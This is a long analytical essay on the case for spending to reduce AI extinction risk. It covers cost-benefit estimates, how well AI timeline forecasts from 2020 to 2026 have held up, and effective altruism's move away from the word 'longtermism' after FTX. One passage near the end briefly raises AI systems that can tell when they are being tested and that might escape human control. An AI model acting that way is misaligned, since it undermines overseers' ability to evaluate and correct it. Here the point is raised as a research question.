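Jones puts the value of an average American's remaining life at 180 years of consumption. He takes a risk of 1% and supposes that spending 1% more reduces that risk by 0.01% of its size, an effectiveness of 0.01:

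0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%

So spending close to 2% of income is justified even if it does very little to reduce the risk. His full model, which makes more optimistic assumptions, gives a figure of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The exceptions are cases where the risk is low and the spending hardly reduces it, so someone who shares Muehlhauser's doubts strongly enough could still reject the conclusion.

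### What is the best use of a donation

A policy can pass the government's test and still be a poor use of charitable money. On their cautious figures, Shulman and Thornley's measures would cost $400 billion and save 181,500 American lives, or $2.2 million per life, which is a good price by the standards of American road safety. If we count lives everywhere, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save five million people at $80,000 each. With their preferred reduction of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 each. Both worldwide figures are well above GiveWell's $4,500 per life, though a donor could choose the cheapest measures in the set.

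Lifland objected to Shulman's argument on the grounds that the US government's willingness to pay for American lives is the wrong standard for people who want to do as much good as possible with limited money, because they could save lives more cheaply abroad. Shulman's argument is about what voters should ask of the state and doesn't settle what a donor or student should do.

A purely selfish person has little reason to work on reducing extinction risk. Shulman and Thornley observe that nearly everyone would benefit from a safer world, but someone who works for one bears much of the burden and gets only a small part of the benefit. They think longtermists, who also care about present people, are well placed to do this work on everyone's behalf.

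They also argue that longtermists should ask governments only for measures that cost-benefit analysis supports. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would remove such a government from office. Ord disagreed that concern for humanity's future must lead to such extremes, because many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without making it outweigh everything else.

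The extra spending might not achieve much anyway, because each safety measure reduces the benefit of the others. In Shulman and Thornley's example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of spread and reduce the total risk to 0.5%. Early detection would then halve the chance of catastrophe after a spread, but this would reduce the total risk by only another 0.25 percentage points.

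Longtermists and everyone else would still differ on some points. Refuges that let a few thousand people rebuild civilisation would do little for most people now alive, so they are hard to justify by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments fund refuges according to how much citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. People who count only present lives also rank nuclear war higher than longtermists do, because it could kill billions while leaving enough survivors for humanity to recover.

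### Gowers's sum

Present lives were still the usual unit in October 2026, when the mathematician Timothy Gowers explained why he had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Jacob Tsimerman had founded it after winning a Fields Medal that summer and announcing that he would leave mathematical research. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes himself as far from expert and very uncertain about the danger. But if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million:

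8.2 billion × 0.001 = 8.2 million

The sum works only if he means 0.1 percentage points. If he meant 0.1% of a 10% risk, mathematicians would save 820,000 people. Gowers doesn't estimate how likely mathematicians are to achieve the reduction, and he reports that Tsimerman himself expects that an international treaty to slow AI development would do far more, especially in the short term.

At GiveWell's price, saving 8.2 million people would cost about $37 billion, so an institute that reduced extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points for less than that would be a better buy than bed nets. If it reduced the risk by only one in a million, as in Alexander's calculation, it would save about 8,200 people and would have to cost less than $37 million to beat bed nets.

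## How well have the short forecasts held up?

Where events have since tested the short AI timelines of 2020–2023, AI has mostly advanced faster than people expected, and the biggest mistake in the best-known model made its dates too late. Critics called the forecasts speculation, and they did depend heavily on judgement, but that could have made them too late as well as too early.

### Weak evidence at the time

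Researchers' survey answers shifted by decades with the wording of the question. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys expected AI to be able to do every task long before it could take over every occupation, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks.

*Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's June 2023 review of AI forecasts, gives the 2016 median dates as 2061 for all tasks and 2138 for all occupations. Grace and colleagues still found a gap of 69 years between the two in the 2023 survey. The question about occupations followed a list of specific jobs, which may have reminded respondents of work that seems hard to automate.

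A critic could therefore have used the same survey to argue that human-level AI was almost a century away. But between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations, and the direction of that change is more trustworthy than either date.

Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a delay that sounded reasonable instead of predicting a year. He cites Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 milestones in 2016 and 2022, so his suspicion can be checked. The predicted dates should have moved six years later if respondents always gave the same delay, and not at all if they had a particular year in mind and learned nothing new. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two.

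Metaculus forecasters were less consistent. Their date for "weakly general" AI started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years and then fell again in April 2022. Most commenters attributed the last fall to PaLM, a Google language model that improved on GPT-3 mainly by using more computation. Alexander thought the rise had happened "for approximately no reason" and that the last fall came from papers confirming what most people already believed. Metaculus users shortened their forecasts months before ChatGPT came out, and neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 moved them much, which counts against the theory that a fluent chatbot frightened everyone into shorter forecasts.

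The choice of forecasters also affects the result. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the main AI companies. The interviews don't show which group is biased. Company researchers see unreleased models, but they also chose to work at companies trying to build AGI, and many own shares in them.

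### The mistake in biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report is the easiest of the early forecasts to check, because she gave a number for each step. In 2025, John Crox compared her assumptions with those in Tom Davidson's later version of the model and with data from the research group Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, draws on that comparison.

Cotra and Davidson were close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper, so they more or less predicted the enormous construction of data centres that followed. They didn't account for developers training their best models for longer, but their larger mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers get the same result from less computation. In the model, efficiency improved by about 30% a year,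 but the measured rate was about 200%.

This matters so much because the gains multiply. "Effective compute" is the amount of computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. The forecasts had it growing 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. The time needed to reach a given target is:

years = log(required increase in effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

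Astral Codex Ten describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. With constant growth, the times are:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Original forecast, with algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| All measured values | 10.7-fold | 12 |

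Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the 22 years. Cotra's actual median was later than this simple calculation implies, partly because she expected growth in spending and hardware to slow. Davidson's version, which also accounted for AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. Crox got 2030 using Epoch's numbers.

Cotra had started from the rate of improvement in the OpenAI study of image recognition, equivalent to 68% a year, and adjusted it downward. Using the unadjusted rate would have cut the 22 years only to 18, so most of the error came from the choice of evidence. The study measured how little computing power developers needed to match a 2012 result, which was by then an easy task with few large improvements left to find. Later research found that efficiency can improve about ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

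The retrospective therefore supports part of the critics' case. Cotra had admitted that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and the blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that she spent her time on the wrong things. Much of the early criticism was about the biological comparisons, which turned out to matter little, since keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities that were themselves uncertain. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now treat as typical.

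The report's forecast of AGI around 2050 was shaky, but its least reliable number made that date too late. Those who dismissed the report as hype wrongly took its uncertainty to mean that AGI would come later than forecast, or never.

The retrospective checks the growth of effective compute against measurements, but it can only compare the date of AGI with what people now expect, so it can't show that 2030 is right. If the model is wrong to put AGI twelve orders of magnitude away, the corrected version will be wrong too. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he has a stake in short forecasts.

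### Milestones that came early and late

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. By mid-2023, six had come earlier than the median forecast and six had come later or were overdue. For the 2022 forecasts, Alexander counted nine milestones that had come early and none that had come late.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Date reached, as of mid-2023 |
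|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best humans at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | not yet |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | 2027 | not yet |

The 2022 respondents predicted that some milestones AI had already reached were still years away. They also expected five other milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT reached them about three months later. The respondents weren't good at judging which tasks would come first, either. The correlation between their predicted order and the actual one was only 0.1 to 0.2.

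Forecasters continued to underestimate AI after 2023. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an article on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed the previous 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months.

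Todd argued in 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, so the result suits him, but he also lists his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had not expected it to reach 97% until 2030.

### What AI can do in December 2026

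AI can now solve some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that in December 2024 the median researcher surveyed expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

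AI can also complete long software tasks on its own. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. By April 2026, the best models could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. Most forecasters on a panel that included Todd had expected models to reach this level by the end of the year.

AI now also speeds up AI development. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

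The wider economy has changed much less. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Transformative AI has not arrived by Cotra's 2020 definition, which would have the world economy doubling every two and a half years.

### Dates that moved later and then earlier

Forecasts made since 2023 have moved in both directions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction for that year. The team later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's timeline, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters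 did.

By the end of 2025, the team had lengthened its forecasts. Newspapers reported this as a retreat, as the Irish Examiner did in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the paper that many others had pushed their dates back as they realised how "jagged" AI's performance was, meaning a model can do well at one task and badly at another that seems no harder.

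The group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, now concentrates on more exact milestones than AGI. An "automated coder" exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave these medians for its arrival:

| | Forecast around the end of 2025 | April 2026 forecast |
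|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 |

The change came partly from measurements showing that the length of task AI could complete had been doubling faster than the forecasters thought, about every four months on Kokotajlo's new estimate. It also came from a judgement by Kokotajlo. He had thought an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year after a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. The difference between one year and three is about 1.6 doublings, so on a simple exponential trend this judgement accounts for about six months of his 18-month revision.

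In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If they work twice as fast, the speed-up is 2, and the quantity (speed-up − 1) is 1. Kokotajlo supposed that this quantity doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20:

months = 5 × log<sub>2</sub>[(20 − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1)]

People disagree widely about the present speed-up, so it is worth seeing how much that matters:

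| Present speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study that METR thinks is biased downward | spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | spring 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, who may overestimate | autumn 2027 |

Even this large disagreement moves the date by less than three years, whereas a change in wording moved the survey dates by about 70 years. The calculation is less reliable if the trend breaks, since nobody has observed a speed-up anywhere near 20.

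Three months later, the group shortened its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

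The main reason was METR's estimate for Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of this happening by then below 4%. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reached a similar view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year.

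These are the shortest forecasts yet from people with a public record, but they share a single source, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's article before she published it. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In 2020, anyone could change Cotra's assumptions and see how the date changed, but in November 2026 outsiders have to trust METR's reading of documents they can't see. The complaint about private judgement has become stronger in this respect, even though the underlying evidence is probably much better.

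### Forecasters who doubt the shortest dates

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) gives a later date, with AI doing 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. It uses eight parameters, while the full AI Futures model has 33. Changing just one parameter in the full model, which controls whether growth in task length itself accelerates, can move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model was published before the assessment of Anthropic, so the same method might well give an earlier date now.

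Some AI Futures forecasters also distrusted their own model. In August, it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland had earlier set his median about a year later than a previous model's to allow for unnoticed mistakes, and he believes events have since proved him right.

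Other experts expect a large but less extreme change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted that AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Such a technology might still not do all the cognitive work a human can. Astral Codex Ten puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who think present methods will stop working.

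The *AI 2027* scenario has turned out too fast, though by less than many critics expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They wrote the scenario and chose how to combine the measures, so an outside assessment would be more convincing. Some of the scenario's political predictions failed. It has China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, but China had not done so by August.

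### Fast progress, early AGI and extinction

The strength of the evidence varies greatly across three claims that people on both sides have often treated as one: that AI progress would be fast, that AGI would come soon, and that extinction is likely soon.

Events since 2020 strongly support the claim that progress would be fast. Developers found more efficient methods faster than Cotra assumed. AI reached most milestones in language, programming and mathematics earlier than surveyed researchers expected, and it beat superforecasters' estimates by wide margins. Predictions about games and housework held up less well, as did the most ambitious promises from company heads. But critics who said advocates were exaggerating the pace of AI research were mostly wrong.

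Most of the AGI dates forecast in 2020–2023 haven't arrived, so whether AGI will come soon is still open. Bengio's range begins in 2028, and Cotra's revised median is 2040. The evidence makes AGI within the lifetimes of most people now alive look much more likely than it did in 2020, which is all the present-generation case originally required. The evidence for AGI "within a few years" is weaker, because that forecast depends on recent trends continuing through kinds of work that AI has not yet automated.

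The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed deadline would count against the shortest forecasts only if nobody had deliberately slowed development. If 2028 ends without a superhuman AI researcher or any such slowdown, Lifland and his colleagues will have been wrong about something important. Evidence against the forecasts could come sooner if the length of task that AI can complete stops doubling, or if later assessments find that AI is speeding up research by less than METR thought.

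Companies might also automate nearly all their AI research and then find that other work remains hard to automate. That would undermine the argument behind Cotra's 2022 revision that systems able to do AI research would soon lead to systems able to do almost everything else.

The forecasting record contains very little evidence about extinction. In Ord's calculation, certainty that superhuman AI will arrive this century would raise the risk only from 10% to 20%. Any further increase would have to come from a higher chance of losing control, and accurate predictions of benchmark scores are little evidence of that. Surveyed researchers seem to have treated the timing of AI and its danger as separate questions, since their median estimate of an extremely bad outcome stayed the same in 2023 while their dates moved closer. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good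 outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

Faster progress may increase the danger indirectly, by leaving less time to solve alignment. Semafor reported that Christiano called the risk of losing control very soon "meaningful". Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. These are serious judgements by people who know the technology, but "meaningful" may be well below "likely", and Irving's estimate has no deadline. Hubinger's estimate is just above 10% within a decade, which still makes survival much more likely.

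Waiting to see whether humanity survives would hardly test such estimates. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction this decade at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. They give survival probabilities of 90% and 99.9%, so survival would favour the second estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to compare the estimates. More useful evidence would come from whether developers can reliably control increasingly capable systems, including systems that can tell when they are being tested. Repeated success would count against the fear of early extinction and repeated failure would support it, whether AGI arrived next year or in 2045.

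## Did beliefs change or only the words? The break with longtermism after FTX

Shorter forecasts gave safety advocates a good reason to stop calling AI risk "long-term". After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the association with longtermism also became embarrassing, because FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had quickly become a major donor to longtermist causes and turned out to have run a fraud. Critics who call the change in language rebranding think that advocates kept the same beliefs, priorities and funders.

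### The book and the bankruptcy

In spring 2022, Alexander noticed in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that "long-termism" was taking up more and more of effective altruism's "branding". His examples were the Long-Term Future Fund, the FTX Future Fund, which promised to improve "humanity's long-term prospects", and the coming launch of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. The book appeared in August, the same month that Giving What We Can and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, opened a Longtermism Fund to the public. *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* (Townsend, Sim and Kit, 2022) listed promoting "key longtermist ideas" among the fund's purposes, alongside reducing the risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

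MacAskill described the book's reception in his reply to Alexander, while reviews were still coming in. He thought most of the coverage was positive, though The New Yorker's profile of him was mixed, and he may not be the best judge of his own reviews. Critics, mostly on Twitter, objected to Elon Musk's endorsement, to effective altruism's ties to billionaires and to utilitarianism, and less to longtermism itself. He also noticed that many people hated the idea of AI risk and saw it as a "tech bro issue" or "doomsday cultism", even though AI takeover was only a small part of the book. So before FTX fell, longtermism's best-known advocate thought it was harder to win people over to AI risk than to longtermism.

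FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had paid for the Future Fund, which supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy. Many grantees had made plans around money that never arrived or that they had to give back. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* lists a special programme for these grantees. Open Philanthropy later stressed that it had never taken donations from FTX, and recalled that Karnofsky had warned, shortly before the collapse, against embracing effective altruism's core ideas "without limits or reservations".

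OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed. If someone dropped the word "longtermism" in 2023, we therefore can't tell from the timing whether they were ashamed of Bankman-Fried, newly convinced that AGI was close, or both.

### Which names changed

In November 2023, Barnes listed signs of a move away from longtermism. Only two were renamings. The others were Zabel's memo, a new fund at Giving What We Can and his own conversations with people in the field. The organisations' pages confirm both renamings and show two further changes, one of them much larger.

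| Old name | New name | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's "Longtermism" portfolio | Global Catastrophic Risks | 2023 | AI and biological risks "aren't only 'long-term' issues" |
| Open Philanthropy's Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) team | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | by November 2023 | none on the team's page |
| Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund | between August and November 2023 | none on Giving What We Can's page |
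| Giving What We Can's cause area "creating a better future" | "reducing global catastrophic risks" | by November 2023 | donors support this work for different reasons |

The Open Philanthropy team had changed its name before. In March 2022 it was still called the Open Philanthropy "Longtermist EA Movement-Building team", and it aimed to support people for "longtermist priority projects". Open Philanthropy had also stopped using the term "near-termism" in 2021, when it faced no scandal, partly because the word gave an inaccurate impression.

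The "longtermism" label stayed in use for months after FTX's bankruptcy. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) announced the fund's first grants, worth $175,000, about a month after the bankruptcy. Berger was still writing about a "Longtermism portfolio" in May 2023, and Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023) still used the name when it reported on that August's grants. A delay of six months or more doesn't look like panic, but embarrassment could still have been a motive, since organisations can take months to agree on a new name.

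The Long-Term Future Fund kept its name, and in April 2024 Giving What We Can still considered it a compelling choice for donors. Arepo, who commented in reply to Barnes, doubted that much of a shift was happening, because several leading effective altruist organisations still seemed to favour longtermist projects heavily. Philosophers also kept using the word "longtermism". The collection *Essays on Longtermism* later prompted a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important*, which argued that people should discuss particular problems instead.

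Some of the new names have since gone too. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, partly because journalists had confused it with OpenAI and some would-be grantees had confused it with George Soros's Open Society Foundations. It split the capacity-building programme between two funds, one for AI and one for other catastrophic risks, but the same people kept doing the same work. Longview is closing the Emerging Challenges Fund this year. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, the fund had granted more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors since 2022, but running it took time that staff could better spend advising major donors.

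### What carried on under the new names

The Emerging Challenges Fund is the plainest evidence for the charge that only the words changed. Months after the renaming, Giving What We Can still described the fund as working to "safeguard the long-term future of humanity", and Longview still chose grants with the help of its research into "the most impactful longtermist organisations". Only the name had changed at that point, though Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* later describes the fund as addressing "global security risks from emerging technologies".

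Funding also mostly continued. Until the end of 2022, about 30% of Open Philanthropy's funding went to its longtermist portfolio and 70% to global health and wellbeing. After the renaming, Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough projects. Its grantees included the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction.

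This continuity is weaker evidence of rebranding than it looks. Suppose a foundation funds pandemic prevention because a pandemic could kill people now alive and could also prevent later generations from existing. If it stops mentioning later generations, it still has a reason to make the same grants. Critics who allege rebranding need cases where the two reasons favour different projects and the organisation still chooses the one longtermism favours after dropping the label.

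There are signs of this. Giving What We Can was still willing to recommend such projects, Townsend told Barnes. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* relays a similar point from Max Nadeau, that nobody needs longtermism to support work on catastrophic risks, but it clearly affects how much weight Open Philanthropy gives to existential risks compared with disasters humanity could recover from. Another commenter on the post thought it hard to explain Open Philanthropy's work on AI safety and biosecurity without giving longtermist writing a large role, and believed that such writing had also influenced most of the leading technical researchers.

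Barnes also asked why effective altruists would give to global health or animal charities at all if preventing catastrophes is the cheapest way to help people alive today. Funders used to answer that the two kinds of work rest on different moral views, and that it is wise to spread money across such views. Someone who defends both kinds of work by their benefits to the present generation can't give that answer. A funder who keeps two separate budgets may still think that the case for the catastrophe budget depends partly on future people.

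But Open Philanthropy's priorities did shift a little. It wanted to spend more on catastrophic risks, partly because the Future Fund's disappearance had left good projects without money. Its stated reasons also included that AI now seemed more clearly likely to transform society within a few decades. After the collapse, it set a higher standard for these grants to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some spending in the FTX years.

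### Who made the argument before FTX fell

Nanda, Alexander and Zabel cannot have been reacting to Bankman-Fried's disgrace. Nanda published his essay nine months before FTX's collapse, and Alexander published his seven months before. Zabel drafted her memo in July 2022, when the Future Fund was still making grants.

These writers were discussing presentation all along, as critics can point out. Alexander worried that "long-termism" added little in "practical and branding situations". But he wrote this publicly under his own name, and his complaint was that the existing brand made a near danger sound remote.

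The early essays show that at least the people who made the argument were sincere, but not why organisations acted on it a year later. Longview and Giving What We Can launched the Longtermism Fund four months after Alexander advised against the word, so his essay can't have been enough to persuade them. Something else must have happened between August 2022 and November 2023.

Townsend helped to announce the Longtermism Fund in August 2022. In June 2023 Zabel published her memo, more convinced of most of it than when she had drafted it. By November, Townsend was telling Barnes that the memo was among the posts whose arguments had persuaded Giving What We Can to rename its cause area. It is believable that these people changed their minds, but we would see the same sequence if the FTX scandal had made them readier to listen.

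### The reasons people gave

Barnes guessed that concern about public relations had driven the changes "almost entirely", and several of the people involved answered him directly.

Zabel replied that public relations was mostly not her reason. She pointed to her 2022 draft and to the shorter timelines that had since "moved me substantially". The draft supports her account of her own thinking, but it is weaker evidence of why her team changed its name, because she presented it as her own hypothesis and not as Open Philanthropy's position.

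Zabel's "mostly" was also accurate, because the memo does discuss reputations. She thought that effective altruism had once been much easier to present to the public than existential risk, but that this advantage had shrunk and perhaps vanished. She also thought that separate brands might help the effective altruists working on global health or animal welfare who felt that longtermists were making their lives harder.

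The choice of which words to drop is also hard to explain by embarrassment over FTX alone. Bankman-Fried had presented himself as an effective altruist, so an organisation that mainly wanted to distance itself from him should have been at least as keen to drop "effective altruism" as "longtermism". Zabel's old team dropped both, but in March 2024 Open Philanthropy still had a programme called Effective Altruism (Global Health and Wellbeing). It had removed "longtermism", which misdescribed a danger it now thought might come soon, and kept "effective altruism" where that still fitted. However, the Future Fund's stated purpose had linked the scandal to longtermism as well.

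Giving What We Can's behaviour also fits its stated reasons. In November 2023 it stopped managing the renamed fund's communications, explaining that it wanted to judge Longview's grants impartially before deciding whether to recommend the fund. It then recommended the fund, and Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, said that half the budget of Giving What We Can's own new Risks and Resilience Fund would go there. Giving up the communications role could look like an attempt to avoid a tainted association, but organisations don't usually recommend and finance a fund they are ashamed to be associated with.

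Vanessa, the technical safety researcher who is not a longtermist, objected to the phrase "PR concerns" because it implied that everyone doing the work was a longtermist and that only outsiders needed a different story. Barnes asked her whether an impartial altruist who gave longtermism almost no credence would do more good by funding work on AI and other catastrophic risks than by donating to animal or global health charities. Vanessa said yes. Ian David Moss, of the Effective Institutions Project, had reached a similar view from rough calculations that counted only the next ten years, though they left out animals. The old name had never described either of them, so the new one suited them without any change in their beliefs.

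Concern about AI also reaches far beyond this circle. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey, in which most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Most of these people were probably not longtermists. Alexander also points out that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good reply to the claim that the warnings are marketing, but it doesn't answer the rebranding charge, because people who make that charge expect the beliefs to have stayed the same.

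The hope of funding may also have been a motive, alongside shame and conviction. Ollie, a commenter who disagreed mildly with Zabel, mentioned that people who might want a grant have a reason not to contradict those who fund effective altruism. Once a major funder preferred "global catastrophic risk", applicants had a reason to prefer it too. No one has shown that this affected any particular renaming, but it would produce the same sudden agreement that made Barnes suspicious.

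### Was the change honest?

Barnes thought it was wrong to persuade people to do something for one reason without telling them that you want it done for another. He also found it disorienting that a community which had promoted longtermism so hard in 2022 nearly disowned the word a year later and hardly mentioned the change.

He had a point about the silence. Open Philanthropy put its explanation for renaming its largest longtermist budget in a footnote to its annual review, published the following year. It was more open later, when it renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" to "Navigating Transformative AI". In its announcement, it admitted that it was partly thinking of its audience, because some people had taken it to be against AI development in general. It also said that it had not changed its mind about the likelihood of losing control of AI, and still found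 extinction "scarily plausible". A funder can choose a name to suit its audience without deceiving anyone, as long as it explains what has changed and what hasn't.

The older wording was not necessarily more honest. Zabel felt uneasy about introducing newcomers to effective altruism when she and her colleagues confidently expected them to end up working on one problem. A student who comes to a meeting about doing good and slowly discovers that the organisers mainly want people to work on AI might feel as misled as Barnes's imaginary recruit.

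Arepo thought the talk of existential risk had been the more dishonest of the two. He argued that it is misleading to tell people AI might kill "you and everyone you know" if you only take seriously the disasters that kill practically everybody, and would ignore one that left more than 0.01% of humanity (about 800,000 people out of eight billion) alive. The objection applies to longtermists who use their listeners' fear of death to recruit them for a cause that treats almost all the deaths as irrelevant, but not to Nanda, who was content to work against the collapse of civilisation as well.

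Whether it is honest to argue for reducing AI risk for the sake of people alive today depends on who is making the argument. A longtermist who believes that AI may kill her listeners within ten years is honest when she says so, but she misleads them if she lets them think their donations would help keep them alive and then spends the money on refuges for a few thousand survivors.

### Do the new words persuade better?

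If organisations changed their names for publicity, they did so without much evidence. In the same 2023 discussion, David Moss of Rethink Priorities, a research group that tests messages for charities, told Barnes that he knew of no study directly comparing the old wording with the new. A funding proposal on Manifund described the debate as largely "a priori speculation". Open Philanthropy contributed $88,240 to experiments, and in November 2024 Rethink Priorities published the results of three pilot studies in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*.

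The limited evidence available in 2022 favoured longtermist messaging, if anything. MacAskill reported in his reply to Alexander that the best-performing messages in earlier Rethink tests were about unspecified threats to people's children and grandchildren, or a good future for their descendants. AI came last when the public rated about ten dangers by how much the government should prepare for them.

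The 2024 studies had very different results. In one, about 2,100 American adults rated a set of ideas on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". A third saw only the names, a third saw only descriptions, and a third saw both. Longtermism did badly in all three groups. When respondents chose their favourite and least favourite ideas, more of them picked longtermism as their least favourite than any other idea, and fewer picked it as their favourite. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well throughout.

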